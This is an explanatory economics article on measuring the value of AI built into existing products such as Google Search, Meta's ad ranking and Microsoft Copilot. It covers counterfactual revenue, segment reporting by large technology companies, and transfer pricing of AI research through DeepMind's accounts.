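# Measuring the value of AI that is built into existing products rather than sold

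## What does it mean to value AI that is not sold on its own?

Companies earn money from artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. They can sell it directly, as a monthly subscription to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or as paid access to a model for other firms' software. They can also build it into a product that they already sell or give away, such as a search engine, a social network or a word processor. AI built into a product in this way is called embedded AI. It has no separate price, and company accounts have no entry for what it earns, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate one.

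Direct sales are much easier to count. A subscription brings in a known sum per user per month. Software developers connect to a model through an API (application programming interface), and the model's owner bills them by the token, the unit of text or other data that the model reads or writes. In English, a token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Prices are listed per million tokens and are normally higher for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, so a customer's bill is the number of each kind multiplied by its rate, added together.

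### Three examples of embedded AI

Google Search often shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, among its results. Users pay nothing for it. Advertisements can appear above, below or within the summary, and Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* explains that those above and below it go through the same auction as other search advertisements. An advertiser who wins a place there pays for the advertisement, not the summary, and the money becomes part of Google's search revenue.

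Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to choose which advertisement each person sees. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a two-stage design. A large model processes thousands of a person's past views, clicks and purchases in advance and stores a compact summary of them. A faster model then uses that summary to rank the advertisements available at that moment. Meta reports that conversions (viewers doing what the advertiser hoped for, such as buying something) rose 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, and that clicks on Facebook advertisements rose 3.5%. These percentages do not show how much money Meta gained, because advertisers could respond to more conversions by spending more with Meta, keep the benefit as cheaper sales, or do some of both. Meta also credits the rises to this design together with its other modelling work, so the percentages do not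 isolate the design's effect.

The third example, the Gemini assistant in Google's Workspace office suite, used to be sold separately. It can summarise emails, help draft documents and take notes in meetings. In January 2025, Google announced that Business and Enterprise plans would include the assistant without an add-on (Google, 2025). Customers had been paying an extra $20 per user per month for it, according to TechSpot, and the base subscription rose from $12 to $14 when the add-on was dropped. The monthly price per user therefore fell from $32 to $14 for customers who had bought the add-on, and rose by $2 for those who had never wanted the AI.

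Neither number alone gives the AI's value, because $20 was the price to customers who had chosen the assistant and $2 is an increase for everyone, including people who never open it. Microsoft has moved the other way with Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users* told staff and students that from 15 April 2026 only holders of a paid Copilot licence could use it directly inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. The boundary between embedded and separately sold AI therefore depends partly on packaging. A company's reported AI revenue can fall when it bundles a popular tool and rise when it unbundles one, even if what the tool does for users barely changes.

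### The quantities that "value" covers

A hypothetical search company illustrates the differences. Its revenue is $100 billion a year before it adds AI answers to its results and $108 billion a year later. The AI costs $3 billion a year to run. Rivals have launched AI answers too, and if the company had not followed, they would have cut its revenue to $95 billion. Its users gain $20 billion from the better answers, and advertisers gain $4 billion after paying for their advertisements.

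The company sells no AI, so its reported AI revenue is 0. Its observed growth is 8. Its incremental revenue, meaning revenue with the AI minus the revenue the same company would have had without it, is 108 minus 95, or 13. Five of that 13 is defensive value: revenue that the AI stops rivals from taking. Defensive value never appears as growth, because the company had that money already and merely kept it. Subtracting the running cost from the 13 leaves a gain of 10, assuming that the company's other costs stay the same. (The 10 still leaves out whatever the company spent on developing the model, which a full account of profit would have to spread over the years of use.)

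The 20 is consumer surplus, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* defines as the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they do pay. Search is free, so users' surplus is the AI's full value to them. The advertisers' 4 is the equivalent surplus for business customers.

| Quantity | In the example | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported AI revenue | 0 | Investors comparing AI companies |
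| Observed growth | 8 | Investors following the company's results |
| Incremental revenue | 13 | Managers deciding whether to keep the AI; investors |
| Gain after running costs | 10 | Investors; tax authorities |
| Users' surplus | 20 | Statisticians; policymakers |
| Business customers' gain | 4 | Advertisers; competition authorities |
| Contribution to GDP | The figures above do not determine it | Statisticians; finance ministries |
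| Strategic weight | No money figure | Policymakers; rival companies |

Tax authorities care about the gain because one subsidiary may own the model while another, in a different country, collects the advertising money, and the two countries have to agree on where the profit arose. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year, measures value by prices, so it mostly excludes the users' 20. The 13 is not added directly to GDP either, because an advertisement is a cost to the firm that buys it and adds to GDP only through what that firm goes on to sell. Strategic weight is how much an AI capability adds to a company's or a country's power to compete, regardless of reported revenue. A government might care a great deal that a domestic company can build a first-rate model, even if that model is used today only to rank advertisements.

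Economists had the same confusion about office computers. *The Three Faces of IT Value* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1994) argued that the long dispute over whether computers were worth the investment had mixed up three questions: whether they raised productivity, whether they improved business performance, and whether they created value for consumers. Using data on 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992, the paper found that computers had raised productivity and substantially benefited consumers, but it found no clear link between computer spending and higher profits or share prices.

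The paper's explanation also applies to embedded AI. If every firm in an industry can buy the same useful input, each firm needs it to keep up, but competition passes the benefit on to customers and no firm earns unusual profits from it. The finding on profits is the paper's least secure, since the paper acknowledges that its modelling techniques need improvement, and its data covered only computer hardware. Still, a company's AI could be very productive and very welcome to its users while barely changing the company's profits.

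Hitt and Brynjolfsson also separate gross returns from net ones. In theory, a firm that spends sensibly keeps buying an input until the last dollar only earns back its cost, so that dollar has a positive gross return and a net return of zero. Almost any reasonable investment has a positive gross return, so finding one is weak evidence that the AI is worth what it costs. In the example, the gross return is 13 and the net return is 10. If the AI cost 14 to run, incremental revenue would still be 13, but the company would lose money.

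### Why the figures do not add up to a total

For society as a whole, the AI is worth 29, leaving aside any costs that rivals save by serving fewer customers. The company gains 10, which is its incremental revenue of 13 minus the 3 of real resources used to run the AI. Users gain 20 and advertisers gain 4. Rivals lose 5, because the company's defensive value is money they would otherwise have earned. Adding the incremental revenue to the users' and advertisers' gains gives 37, which is too high because it leaves out the running cost and the rivals' loss.

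Even the total of 29 is right only if advertisers would not have spent the other 8 of incremental revenue with anyone else. If they took it from their television and newspaper budgets, broadcasters and newspapers lose 8 and the total drops to 21. The observed growth of 8 should not be added to the total, because the 13 already includes it.

Revenue kept from a rival is a transfer in the loose sense that one party's gain is another's loss. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, uses "economic transfer" more strictly, for payments that bring no good or service in return, such as taxes and grants. The 5 falls outside that definition because the advertiser gets an advertisement whichever search engine it pays. An analyst adding up society's gains would still cancel the 5 against the rival's loss, but to the search company's owners it is worth as much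 as any other revenue.

Economists who study research spending call competitors' losses "business stealing" and weigh them against knowledge spillovers, the benefit that other firms get from ideas they did not pay to develop. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* separates the two effects in data on American firms and finds that spillovers outweigh business stealing, with gross returns to society at least twice the returns to the firm doing the research. That ratio is for research and development in general and gives no multiplier for embedded AI, but it does mean that a company's private gain could be well below the social gain, even after allowing for what the company takes from its rivals.

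### The counterfactual

Most of these figures depend on a number that nobody observes. The 95 in the example is a counterfactual, an estimate of what revenue would have been without the AI. Analysts working from the same accounts can choose different counterfactuals and so disagree about how much the AI added, or even whether it made or lost money. Using last year's revenue as the comparison gives 8, or 5 after running costs. Using 95 gives 13, or 10 after costs. If the search market was booming and the company would have reached 106 without the AI, then the AI added only 2 and, with a running cost of 3, lost money.

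The UK government's guidance addresses the same difficulty in public projects. Its baseline, "business as usual", is what is expected to happen if the project does not go ahead. This differs from doing nothing, because people and organisations will still pursue their aims by other means. The guidance calls outcomes that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and warns that overstating the risks of business as usual makes a project look unduly attractive. The warning also applies to embedded AI, because a company that wants to justify its spending has an incentive to exaggerate how badly it would do without the AI, and outsiders can rarely check its account.

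Growth can understate or overstate the AI's contribution. In the invented example it understates it, because it leaves out the defensive 5. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer in which the extra annual sales per customer from several AI tools equaled roughly 5.5–6.2% of the growth in revenue per user across global e-commerce between 2023 and 2024. If a retailer grew at the industry rate, crediting all of its growth to AI like this would overstate the AI's contribution by a factor of more than fifteen.

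Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) credited AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, with "driving incremental total query growth". *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reported that, a year later, lower earnings from AI Mode were among the reasons given for slowing search growth. Both can be true, since the first concerns queries and the second revenue, but neither shows how much revenue Google would have had without AI.

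The estimate also depends on whether one company or the whole industry goes without AI. Suppose there are two search companies like the one in the example, each earning 100 before AI and 108 after, and each facing a fall to 95 if it alone went without. Each can correctly report incremental revenue of 13, for a total of 26. But if neither had adopted AI and both had stayed at 100, their joint revenue would be only 16 lower than it is now. The other 10 is revenue that each would lose to the other by going without AI alone, 5 apiece. After running costs of 3 each, the two companies together gain 10, although each would report a gain of 10 for itself. An analyst who adds up companies' own estimates will therefore overstate what the industry gained.

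The value of AI to users also depends on whether they lose it in one product or everywhere. Someone who loses AI answers from one search engine can switch to another and lose very little, while someone who loses them everywhere loses much more. Surveys of what AI is worth to its users generally ask about losing it everywhere. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked Americans what payment they would accept to go without all AI chatbots for a month, and they caution that respondents may not have had the AI inside search results in mind. Because users can switch, the answers cannot simply be divided among companies by number of users.

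Consumer surplus, income and output cannot stand in for one another, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats them as different objects of evaluation. An estimate of embedded AI's value is usable only if it is reported with the quantity measured, the party who gains and the counterfactual.

### Where the evidence comes from

Analysts have six main kinds of evidence. Companies disclose some information about their AI, more often usage and percentage lifts than amounts of money. Prices help when one part of a company charges another for the AI or an outside seller offers something similar. Experiments withhold the AI from a randomly chosen group and compare that group with users who have it, which is the most direct way to observe what would happen without the AI, at least for as long as the experiment runs. Surveys ask users how much they would need to be paid to give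 up a product, and productivity studies measure the time it saves them at work. National accounts record what is bought and sold in markets. Financial markets value the whole company and revise that value quickly. For example, Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on its October 2026 results (Love and Alba, 2026, *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*), but a fall like that reflects everything in the results, not just AI.

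## What do companies report about the AI inside their products?

An American company with publicly traded shares has to publish results for the parts of its business, called segments, as well as for the whole. ASC 280, a chapter of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's (FASB) accounting standards, defines a segment as a part of the company that can earn revenue and incur expenses, that has its own financial figures, and whose results the "chief operating decision maker" (usually the chief executive) regularly reviews when deciding where to put money. A segment needs its own entry in the accounts if it makes up at least 10% of the company by revenue, profit or assets.

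Published figures follow the way management has organised the company. If the chief executive reviews a search business, the company reports figures for a search business, and the contribution of the AI inside the search engine is not shown separately from that unit's revenue and costs. An AI feature with no revenue or accounts of its own cannot be a segment. A central laboratory that builds models for the rest of the company generally cannot be one either, because it earns no revenue.

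FASB tightened the rules in 2023 with an amendment, ASU 2023-07, which first applied to annual reports for 2024. Companies now have to disclose the significant expenses that the chief executive regularly sees for each segment. This could have revealed the cost of AI, but companies can report whatever expense categories their management uses. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* splits the $203.3 billion that Google Services spent in 2025 into $45.1 billion of employee compensation and $158.2 billion of "other costs and expenses", which rose 14% in a year. That second category presumably includes the cost of generating AI answers in search, but it also includes what Google pays phone makers and browsers to send it searches, and Alphabet does not break it down further.

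### Alphabet

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three segments. Google Services contains Search, YouTube and the other consumer products. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, Google Cloud earns mainly fees and subscriptions from the cloud platform rented to other businesses and from the Workspace office suite. Other Bets holds smaller companies such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

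Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini assistant for Workspace fall in different reporting segments. The assistant's revenue is counted in Cloud, together with what outside businesses pay for Google's models and computing capacity. S&P Global (2026) put Cloud's revenue at $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 82% from a year earlier, and credited demand for AI infrastructure, generative AI applications and data analytics. None of the three has a published share of the total. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) mentioned adoption of AI Overviews and AI Mode and then Search revenue growth of 17%, but gave no figure for how much of the growth came from AI.

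Alphabet books much of the cost of its shared models outside its three segments, in a category called "Alphabet-level activities". Alphabet says this category includes centralised research on advanced AI and on "developing the frontier models that serve our businesses". The category lost $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. Subtracting the company's total profit from the combined segment profits in OpenCapital's *Segment operating income* gives a loss of $5.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier.

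Google Services therefore looks more profitable than it would if it paid for the general models it uses. It made $139.4 billion in 2025, a margin of 41%. If it had borne the entire Alphabet-level loss, the margin would have been 36%. This five-point difference is an upper limit on the correction, because Google Cloud uses the same models and the category contains other corporate costs. The loss is also an imprecise measure of what the models cost, because Alphabet says only that "certain" shared AI research is included. The definition names development costs, while the cost of running a finished model inside Search is separate and presumably stays with Google Services.

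Microsoft, by contrast, spreads its operating expenses on AI infrastructure and training across the segments that benefit, generally in proportion to their gross margin, meaning revenue minus the direct cost of what they sell. In the financial year to June 2026, the segment containing Office earned 51% of Microsoft's gross margin, the one containing its cloud platform 35%, and the one containing Windows, Xbox and Bing 14%. A shared AI expense of $100 spread this way over all three would have been split $51, $35 and $14, regardless of how much each used the AI. Differences between the profit margins of Google's and Microsoft's segments therefore partly reflect how each company allocates its AI expenses.

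### Microsoft

Unlike Alphabet, Microsoft has published a figure for AI as a whole. In October 2024 it told investors that its "AI business" would pass an annual revenue run rate of $10 billion in the next quarter. A run rate is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Chief executive Satya Nadella put it at $13 billion, up 175% from a year earlier, on the January 2025 earnings call, which Fortune (2025) published. The next figure came fifteen months later, when Microsoft (2026) reported a run rate of $37 billion, up 123%, for the quarter ending in March. That corresponds to about $9.3 billion in the quarter, or 11% of the company's revenue.

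Microsoft gave no updated figure with its results in July 2026. The *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from October, gives growth rates for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform (48%), and for Foundry, its service for building software on AI models (more than tripled), but the prepared remarks contain no run rate for AI.

It is also unclear what the $37 billion covers. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), a September filing that defines the metrics the company will now give investors, has no entry for AI revenue. The investment firm BOND guessed that the earlier $13 billion probably included Azure's AI services, access to OpenAI's models through Azure, and the Copilot assistants in Microsoft's office, programming and business software. If that is right, the figure leaves out the AI that ranks advertisements on Bing or posts on LinkedIn.

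Most of Microsoft's AI revenue seems to come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which Microsoft holds a stake. In July 2026 Microsoft disclosed that it had earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* reports Bloomberg's estimate that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, which assumes that the AI business kept growing at 123%.

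The estimate can be reproduced. Growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter. Applying that rate backwards and forwards from the March quarter's run rate of $37 billion gives run rates of about $25 billion, $30 billion, $37 billion and $45 billion for the four quarters of the financial year. Actual revenue in each quarter is a fourth of its run rate, so the year's revenue comes to about $34 billion, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 70% of that. Dividing the $24.1 billion by the March run rate would give 65%, and by the June run rate 53%. Neither percentage would be meaningful, because a year's sales and an annualised quarter cover different periods, and in a business growing this fast the year's revenue and the run rate differ widely.

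The 70% estimate assumes steady growth and that Microsoft counts everything OpenAI pays it as AI revenue. Even a rough estimate is useful for valuing embedded AI, because none of OpenAI's payments are for AI inside a Microsoft product. OpenAI pays Microsoft for cloud computing and the cost of building models, and also pays it a share of OpenAI's own revenue. That leaves about $10 billion for the year, which includes the AI that every other Azure customer buys as well as the Copilots.

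Analysts disagree about how to regard the money Microsoft receives from OpenAI. Jackson Ader of the investment bank KeyBanc told Bloomberg that it looks better the more of it comes from services Microsoft provides rather than returns on its investment. Microsoft reports the two as a single total, so its disclosure doesn't show how much comes from each. Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, has argued that much of Microsoft's AI revenue is OpenAI's computing bill presented as growth.

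Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That is an annual rate of $40 billion from one customer, more than the $37 billion Microsoft had reported for its whole AI business two quarters before. ASC 280 requires a company to report any customer that provides 10% or more of a year's revenue. OpenAI provided 7% in the last financial year, but if its share stays near 11%, Microsoft will have to report it.

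Microsoft also redrew its segments in September 2026, cutting them from three to two. On the restated figures, "Agents and Infra" accounted for $268.1 billion of the company's $331.8 billion revenue in the last financial year. The segment includes more than AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and the infrastructure to run them. It also contains $37.3 billion of licences for Office and server software and $8.3 billion of consulting and support. Microsoft used to call the consulting and support "Enterprise and partner services" and now calls the same services "Frontier and support services".

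### Meta and Amazon

Meta and Amazon have each reported figures for AI built into their products. These are more relevant to embedded AI than Microsoft's figure, but their definitions create different problems.

On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the annual run rate going through its "end-to-end" AI advertising tools had passed $60 billion. With these tools, an advertiser supplies a goal and a budget, and Meta's software handles most of the rest, including who sees the advertisement and where. The $60 billion is everything that advertisers spend through the tools. Many of them would have bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram anyway, so the extra revenue due to the AI is unknown and probably much smaller. However, the ranking models described in the previous section work on all of Meta's advertisements, and the $60 billion excludes any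 revenue they add from advertisements bought by hand.

Amazon's figure comes closest to incremental revenue. In October 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy said that Rufus, the AI assistant in Amazon's shop, was on track to produce over $10 billion a year in incremental sales. Sales exceed Amazon's revenue, though, because Amazon keeps only its fees on goods from other merchants. Jassy also said that shoppers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Some gap would appear even if Rufus had no effect on purchases, because people who ask questions about a product are often already thinking of buying it.

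Amazon said during 2025 that AI in its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a revenue run rate of several billion dollars and was growing by more than 100% a year. Amazon reports AWS as a separate segment and splits its retail business between two others, North America and International, so AI sold to businesses and AI that helps shoppers appear in different parts of its accounts.

### Can the figures be compared?

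The headline AI figures from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can't be meaningfully ranked because they measure different things. Meta's $60 billion is the total spending that passes through a set of tools, Microsoft's $37 billion comes mostly from selling computing capacity to an AI company, and Amazon's $10 billion is an estimate of the extra purchases due to its shopping assistant. Only Amazon claims to have subtracted the purchases that would have happened anyway.

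Percentages have the same problem. OpenAI supplied 7% of Microsoft's total revenue last year but about 70% of its estimated AI revenue. On its July call, Microsoft (2026) said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than the companies that build the most advanced models. All three figures can be correct, but they leave very different impressions.

An analyst also can't simply follow one company through time, because the company may change which products its figures cover. Azure's growth rate is a common stand-in for Microsoft's AI growth, but in September Microsoft moved several products out of Azure. These included its security assistant, some healthcare products and the cloud services of GitHub, a platform for programmers that includes one of Microsoft's most popular AI tools. The move changed Azure's growth for the last financial year only from 41% to 40%, and Microsoft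 rightly restated the past figures. It has not done the same for its AI run rate. It has published only two values, fifteen months apart, and nobody outside Microsoft can check that both cover the same products.

### Should companies report more?

The companies mainly argue that AI shares its costs with their other products. On the October 2026 call, Nadella described a customer's AI agent that draws on data from Copilot, is built in Foundry, uses an Azure database, and relies on two other Microsoft products to track and secure it. "We look at all of this as the same infrastructure", he said. Chief financial officer Amy Hood added that the products are far more integrated than they used to be. Microsoft runs one pool of computing capacity and moves it to wherever demand is strongest, so a profit figure for AI alone would depend heavily on how accountants divided the pool's cost.

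Companies also have commercial reasons for keeping quiet. A published margin on AI would help rivals see where to compete and large customers see how much room they have to bargain. FASB considered and rejected an exemption for competitive harm when it wrote the original segment standard in 1997. A company therefore cannot leave out a segment to keep its results secret, but it may still choose not to manage AI as a segment to avoid disclosing them.

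Those who want more disclosure can answer that some has proved possible. The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026) notes that Amazon has published revenue for AWS since 2015, while Microsoft long gave only a growth rate for Azure. The missing figure mattered to regulators as well as investors, because the European Commission had to argue that Azure was important enough to fall under its rules for dominant digital platforms without knowing Azure's revenue. Microsoft has now reported Azure revenue of $101.9 billion for the last financial year.

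eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) names two gaps that remain, Azure's profitability and OpenAI's share of its revenue. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Azure's growth last year. On the restated figures that would be nearly $15 billion of a $29 billion increase, so it makes a large difference whether they are right.

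The joint-cost argument is a good reason to distrust any profit figure for AI, but a much weaker reason to withhold revenue where customers pay a separate price, as they do for Copilot licences and metered use of models. Companies could easily publish those sales under a fixed definition. The AI inside Search or Meta's advertising has no separate sales, so the most useful disclosure would be the company's own estimate of incremental revenue and the method behind it.

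| Company | Figure | Date | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Alphabet-level loss of $16.8 billion | 2025 | Certain shared AI research, including development of general models; other corporate costs | Any revenue from AI; probably the cost of running models in Search |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud revenue of $24.8 billion, up 82% | April–June 2026 | Cloud platform, AI sold to businesses, all of Workspace | AI in Search and YouTube |
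| Microsoft | "AI business" run rate of $37 billion, up 123% | January–March 2026 | No published definition; probably Azure AI, OpenAI's payments and the Copilots | Probably AI in Bing and LinkedIn |
| Microsoft | $24.1 billion from OpenAI | Year to June 2026 | Payments for services and a share of OpenAI's revenue | AI sold to all other customers |
| Meta | Run rate above $60 billion | October 2025 | All spending through end-to-end AI advertising tools | AI ranking of other advertisements; any counterfactual |
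| Amazon | Over $10 billion a year in extra sales from Rufus | October 2025 | Estimated additional purchases | Other AI in the shop; the running cost |
| Amazon | AWS AI run rate of several billion dollars | 2025 | AI sold to cloud customers | All AI in the shop |

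## What do the prices charged inside a company reveal?

Alphabet does not publish what its AI research earns inside Google Search, but its subsidiaries bill one another for that research, and some of the totals are public. DeepMind Technologies Limited, a London company that Google bought in 2014, charges the rest of the group for AI research, and British law requires it to publish accounts. The fee is a transfer price, the price one part of a company charges another. It appears to be the figure an analyst of embedded AI most needs, because it is a price for AI that never goes on sale.

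The companies within a corporate group charge each other mainly because of tax. A large company is legally a group of smaller ones, usually at least one in each country where it does much business, and each pays tax on its own profit. If a laboratory in Britain gives a model free of charge to an advertising company in Ireland, all the profit from the model arises in Ireland and Britain collects no tax on it. Managers also use internal prices so that each unit considers the cost of the shared resources it uses. A group can keep one set of prices for its managers and another for tax, and a subsidiary's published accounts normally show the tax prices.

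Most countries judge a transfer price by what two unrelated companies would have agreed for the same transaction. This is the arm's-length standard, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explains how to apply it in its Transfer Pricing Guidelines. The standard works well for goods that unrelated companies also trade, such as crude oil, but badly for an advertising model that its owner would never license to a rival.

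### Four ways to price a shared model

The hypothetical search company from the first section can illustrate the methods. Its AI adds $13 billion a year in revenue and costs $3 billion a year to run. Suppose that a separate laboratory company in the same group runs the model and also spends $2 billion a year developing it, for total costs of $5 billion a year. The group then gains $8 billion a year.

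| Method | How it would price a model that a sister company uses | Search company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | Charge what outside customers pay for similar use; here, $7 billion for the same number of tokens | $7 billion a year |
| Cost plus | Add a normal profit, here 10%, to the laboratory's costs | $5.5 billion a year |
| Profit split | Divide the joint profit of $8 billion by contribution, here equally, and add the laboratory's half to its costs | $9 billion a year |
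| Discounted income | Forecast the profit from owning the model, here $8 billion a year for three years, and convert it into a sum today, here at 15% a year | $18.3 billion once |

Under the discounted income method, the search company buys the model outright and takes over the yearly costs. Discounting reduces later profits because the buyer has to wait for them and may never receive them. At 15% a year, the first $8 billion counts as $6.96 billion, the second as $6.05 billion and the third as $5.26 billion, for a total of $18.3 billion.

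The pricing method changes how much of the profit each company reports. If the laboratory's country taxes profit at 25% and the search company's at 15%, the group pays $1.25 billion in tax under cost plus and $1.6 billion under the profit split. The AI is worth $8 billion a year to the group before tax under either method.

### The efficient internal price

In *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956), Jack Hirshleifer worked out which internal price would lead self-interested divisions to maximise the whole company's profit. If the shared product has no outside market, that price is marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

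Let R(q) be the revenue that AI adds when the search company uses it on q queries, and C(q) the laboratory's cost of serving them. The group's profit is highest where R′(q) = C′(q), so that one more AI answer brings in exactly what it costs. A search company that pays a price p per answer will add AI until R′(q) = p, so it chooses the best volume for the group only if p equals the marginal cost at that volume. For example, suppose an AI answer costs 0.2 cents to generate and the laboratory charges 0.5 cents. The search company will not use AI on a query where it would add 0.3 cents of revenue, and the group loses 0.1 cents of profit.

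A price like this helps a company decide how much AI to use, but it is a poor measure of what the AI is worth because it equals the value of only the least valuable answer. Suppose the best AI answer adds 2 cents of revenue and the value falls evenly to 0.2 cents at the trillionth. The average answer then adds 1.1 cents, so the AI adds $11 billion in total, while the laboratory receives $2 billion at 0.2 cents each. If engineers halved the cost of an answer, the efficient price would also halve, even though the AI would be worth more to the group. Marginal cost also leaves out development, so in the table's example, a price that covered only the $3 billion running cost would give the laboratory a loss of $2 billion every year.

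Hirshleifer concluded that when a product has a competitive outside market, the right internal price is the market price. This matters for AI because a cloud company short of computing capacity gives up a paying customer when it uses a chip for its own search engine. The true cost of using the chip is then the lost rent, which may be far more than the cost of the electricity.

### DeepMind's accounts

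DeepMind's fee resembles cost-plus pricing. DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes all the company's turnover as "research and development remuneration from other group undertakings", and the company includes a margin when it calculates the fee. The figures for 2022 come from the previous year's accounts, DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). The mark-ups and "other expenses" below are calculated by subtracting and dividing the published numbers.

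| £ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1,081 | 1,526.9 | 1,325.4 |
| Administrative expenses | 1,010 | 1,390.6 | 1,114.3 |
| Turnover above expenses | 71 | 136.2 | 211.1 |
| Mark-up on expenses | 7.0% | 9.8% | 18.9% |
| Staff and related costs | 594.5 | 826.2 | 1,011.9 |
| Other expenses | about 415 | 564.5 | 102.4 |

DeepMind's turnover fell 13% in 2024, the year Google launched AI Overviews. The fee followed DeepMind's costs. A fall of that size would be hard to explain if the fee had followed the value of the AI to Google's products. DeepMind Technologies attributes the drop in its expenses to lower recharges, which are bills from other Alphabet companies for things they bought on its behalf. Staff costs rose 22%, so the whole drop came from other expenses, which shrank by more than 80%. The company does not break these down. The accounts would look like this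 if, for instance, another Alphabet company had started paying directly for computing, but other reorganisations could have had the same effect.

The mark-up almost doubled in the same year. At the 2023 rate of 9.8%, turnover in 2024 would have been about £1,224 million, so the higher mark-up added about £102 million. Part of the rise may come from a change in the mix of costs. Groups often pass on certain costs without adding a margin, and a company that sheds such costs will show a higher average mark-up even if its contract stays the same. If DeepMind had earned its margin only on staff costs, the mark-up on those costs would have been about 12% in 2022, 16.5% in 2023 and 20.9% in 2024. The mix of costs could therefore explain around half of the latest increase. A change in the contract, or a difference between the costs in the accounts and those in the fee formula, could explain the rest.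 The 2025 accounts should help show whether the higher mark-up lasted. They were due by 30 September 2026, according to Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, an entry in the UK's register of companies.

The company in these accounts is also smaller than the laboratory people usually mean by "DeepMind". Google merged its DeepMind and Google Brain research teams into Google DeepMind in 2023, but DeepMind Technologies reported that this had no effect on its operations. Other Alphabet companies employ all the people who do its research and recharge the cost to it. Its 2024 turnover was about $1.7 billion at that year's exchange rate, while the Alphabet-level loss was $10.5 billion. That loss grew in 2024 while DeepMind's fee shrank. Even allowing for the other corporate costs in the loss, the size of the gap suggests that the fee covers only a fraction of what Alphabet spends on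 developing models.

### Who owns the model?

A company that does research on contract gets paid whether or not the research succeeds. The customer carries the risk and normally owns the results. DeepMind recognises its revenue as it does the work, because the other Alphabet companies benefit from its service at the same time. This suggests that the resulting models and patents mostly belong to other companies in the group.

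DeepMind's balance sheet is weak evidence about whether the company owns Google's Gemini models. It lists no models, and its only intangible asset (one without physical form, such as a patent) is £1.2 million of goodwill. But DeepMind could own every Gemini model and still publish this balance sheet, because accounting rules require companies to treat research as an expense when they incur it, and DeepMind judged that none of its development spending met the conditions for counting as an asset.

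If other companies own the models, they also collect any return above DeepMind's fee. Google's Irish subsidiary had turnover of €95.1 billion in its latest financial year, according to The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026). If better AI had raised that turnover by only 1%, the gain would have been about €950 million, several times what DeepMind earned above its costs in 2024, but a cost-plus fee would have stayed the same.

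Tax authorities do not have to accept this arrangement just because a contract describes it. Under the OECD's guidelines, they look at which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit the asset (DEMPE for short). They also look at who controls that work, who supplies the money and equipment, and who bears the risk. A company with legal title but no other role has little claim to the profit, and one that supplies money without controlling the risk should earn no more than a risk-free rate.

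AI makes the DEMPE test harder to apply. Search users' clicks can help improve a model, so the company that exploits the model also enhances it, and engineers in several countries may work on the same system. Control can also move between countries. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California in August 2026, with Koray Kavukcuoglu moving there and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, taking a strategic role as chairman. If the important research decisions are now made in California, Britain has a weaker case for taxing more than a cost-plus profit, though its case may be stronger for the years when people in London made more of those decisions.

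### The OECD's proposed changes

In June 2026 the OECD published a draft revision of its guidelines' chapter on intra-group services. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Clarifies Intragroup Services in Proposed Guide Update* (2026) describes these services as work by one group company that clearly benefits another and that an independent company in a similar position would pay for. Contract research is an obvious candidate, and the draft names research and development among the services groups commonly provide, according to EY's *OECD releases Public Consultation Document on 'Revisions to Chapter VII'* (2026).

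PwC's *Beyond cost-plus* (2026) notes that, under the draft, nobody should presume that a cost-based method is right for a service. A profit split may suit services that are highly integrated with the customer's business or that contribute something unique. Under the draft, a common method related to cost plus, which compares the supplier's net profit margin with those of independent companies, may also be unreliable when the supplier holds valuable intellectual property. One of the draft's 21 new examples is an AI-driven healthcare service in which the provider also transfers intangible assets to the customer, so a fee for the provider's time would not cover everything supplied. PwC advises companies to review any services that use AI and are now priced at cost plus.

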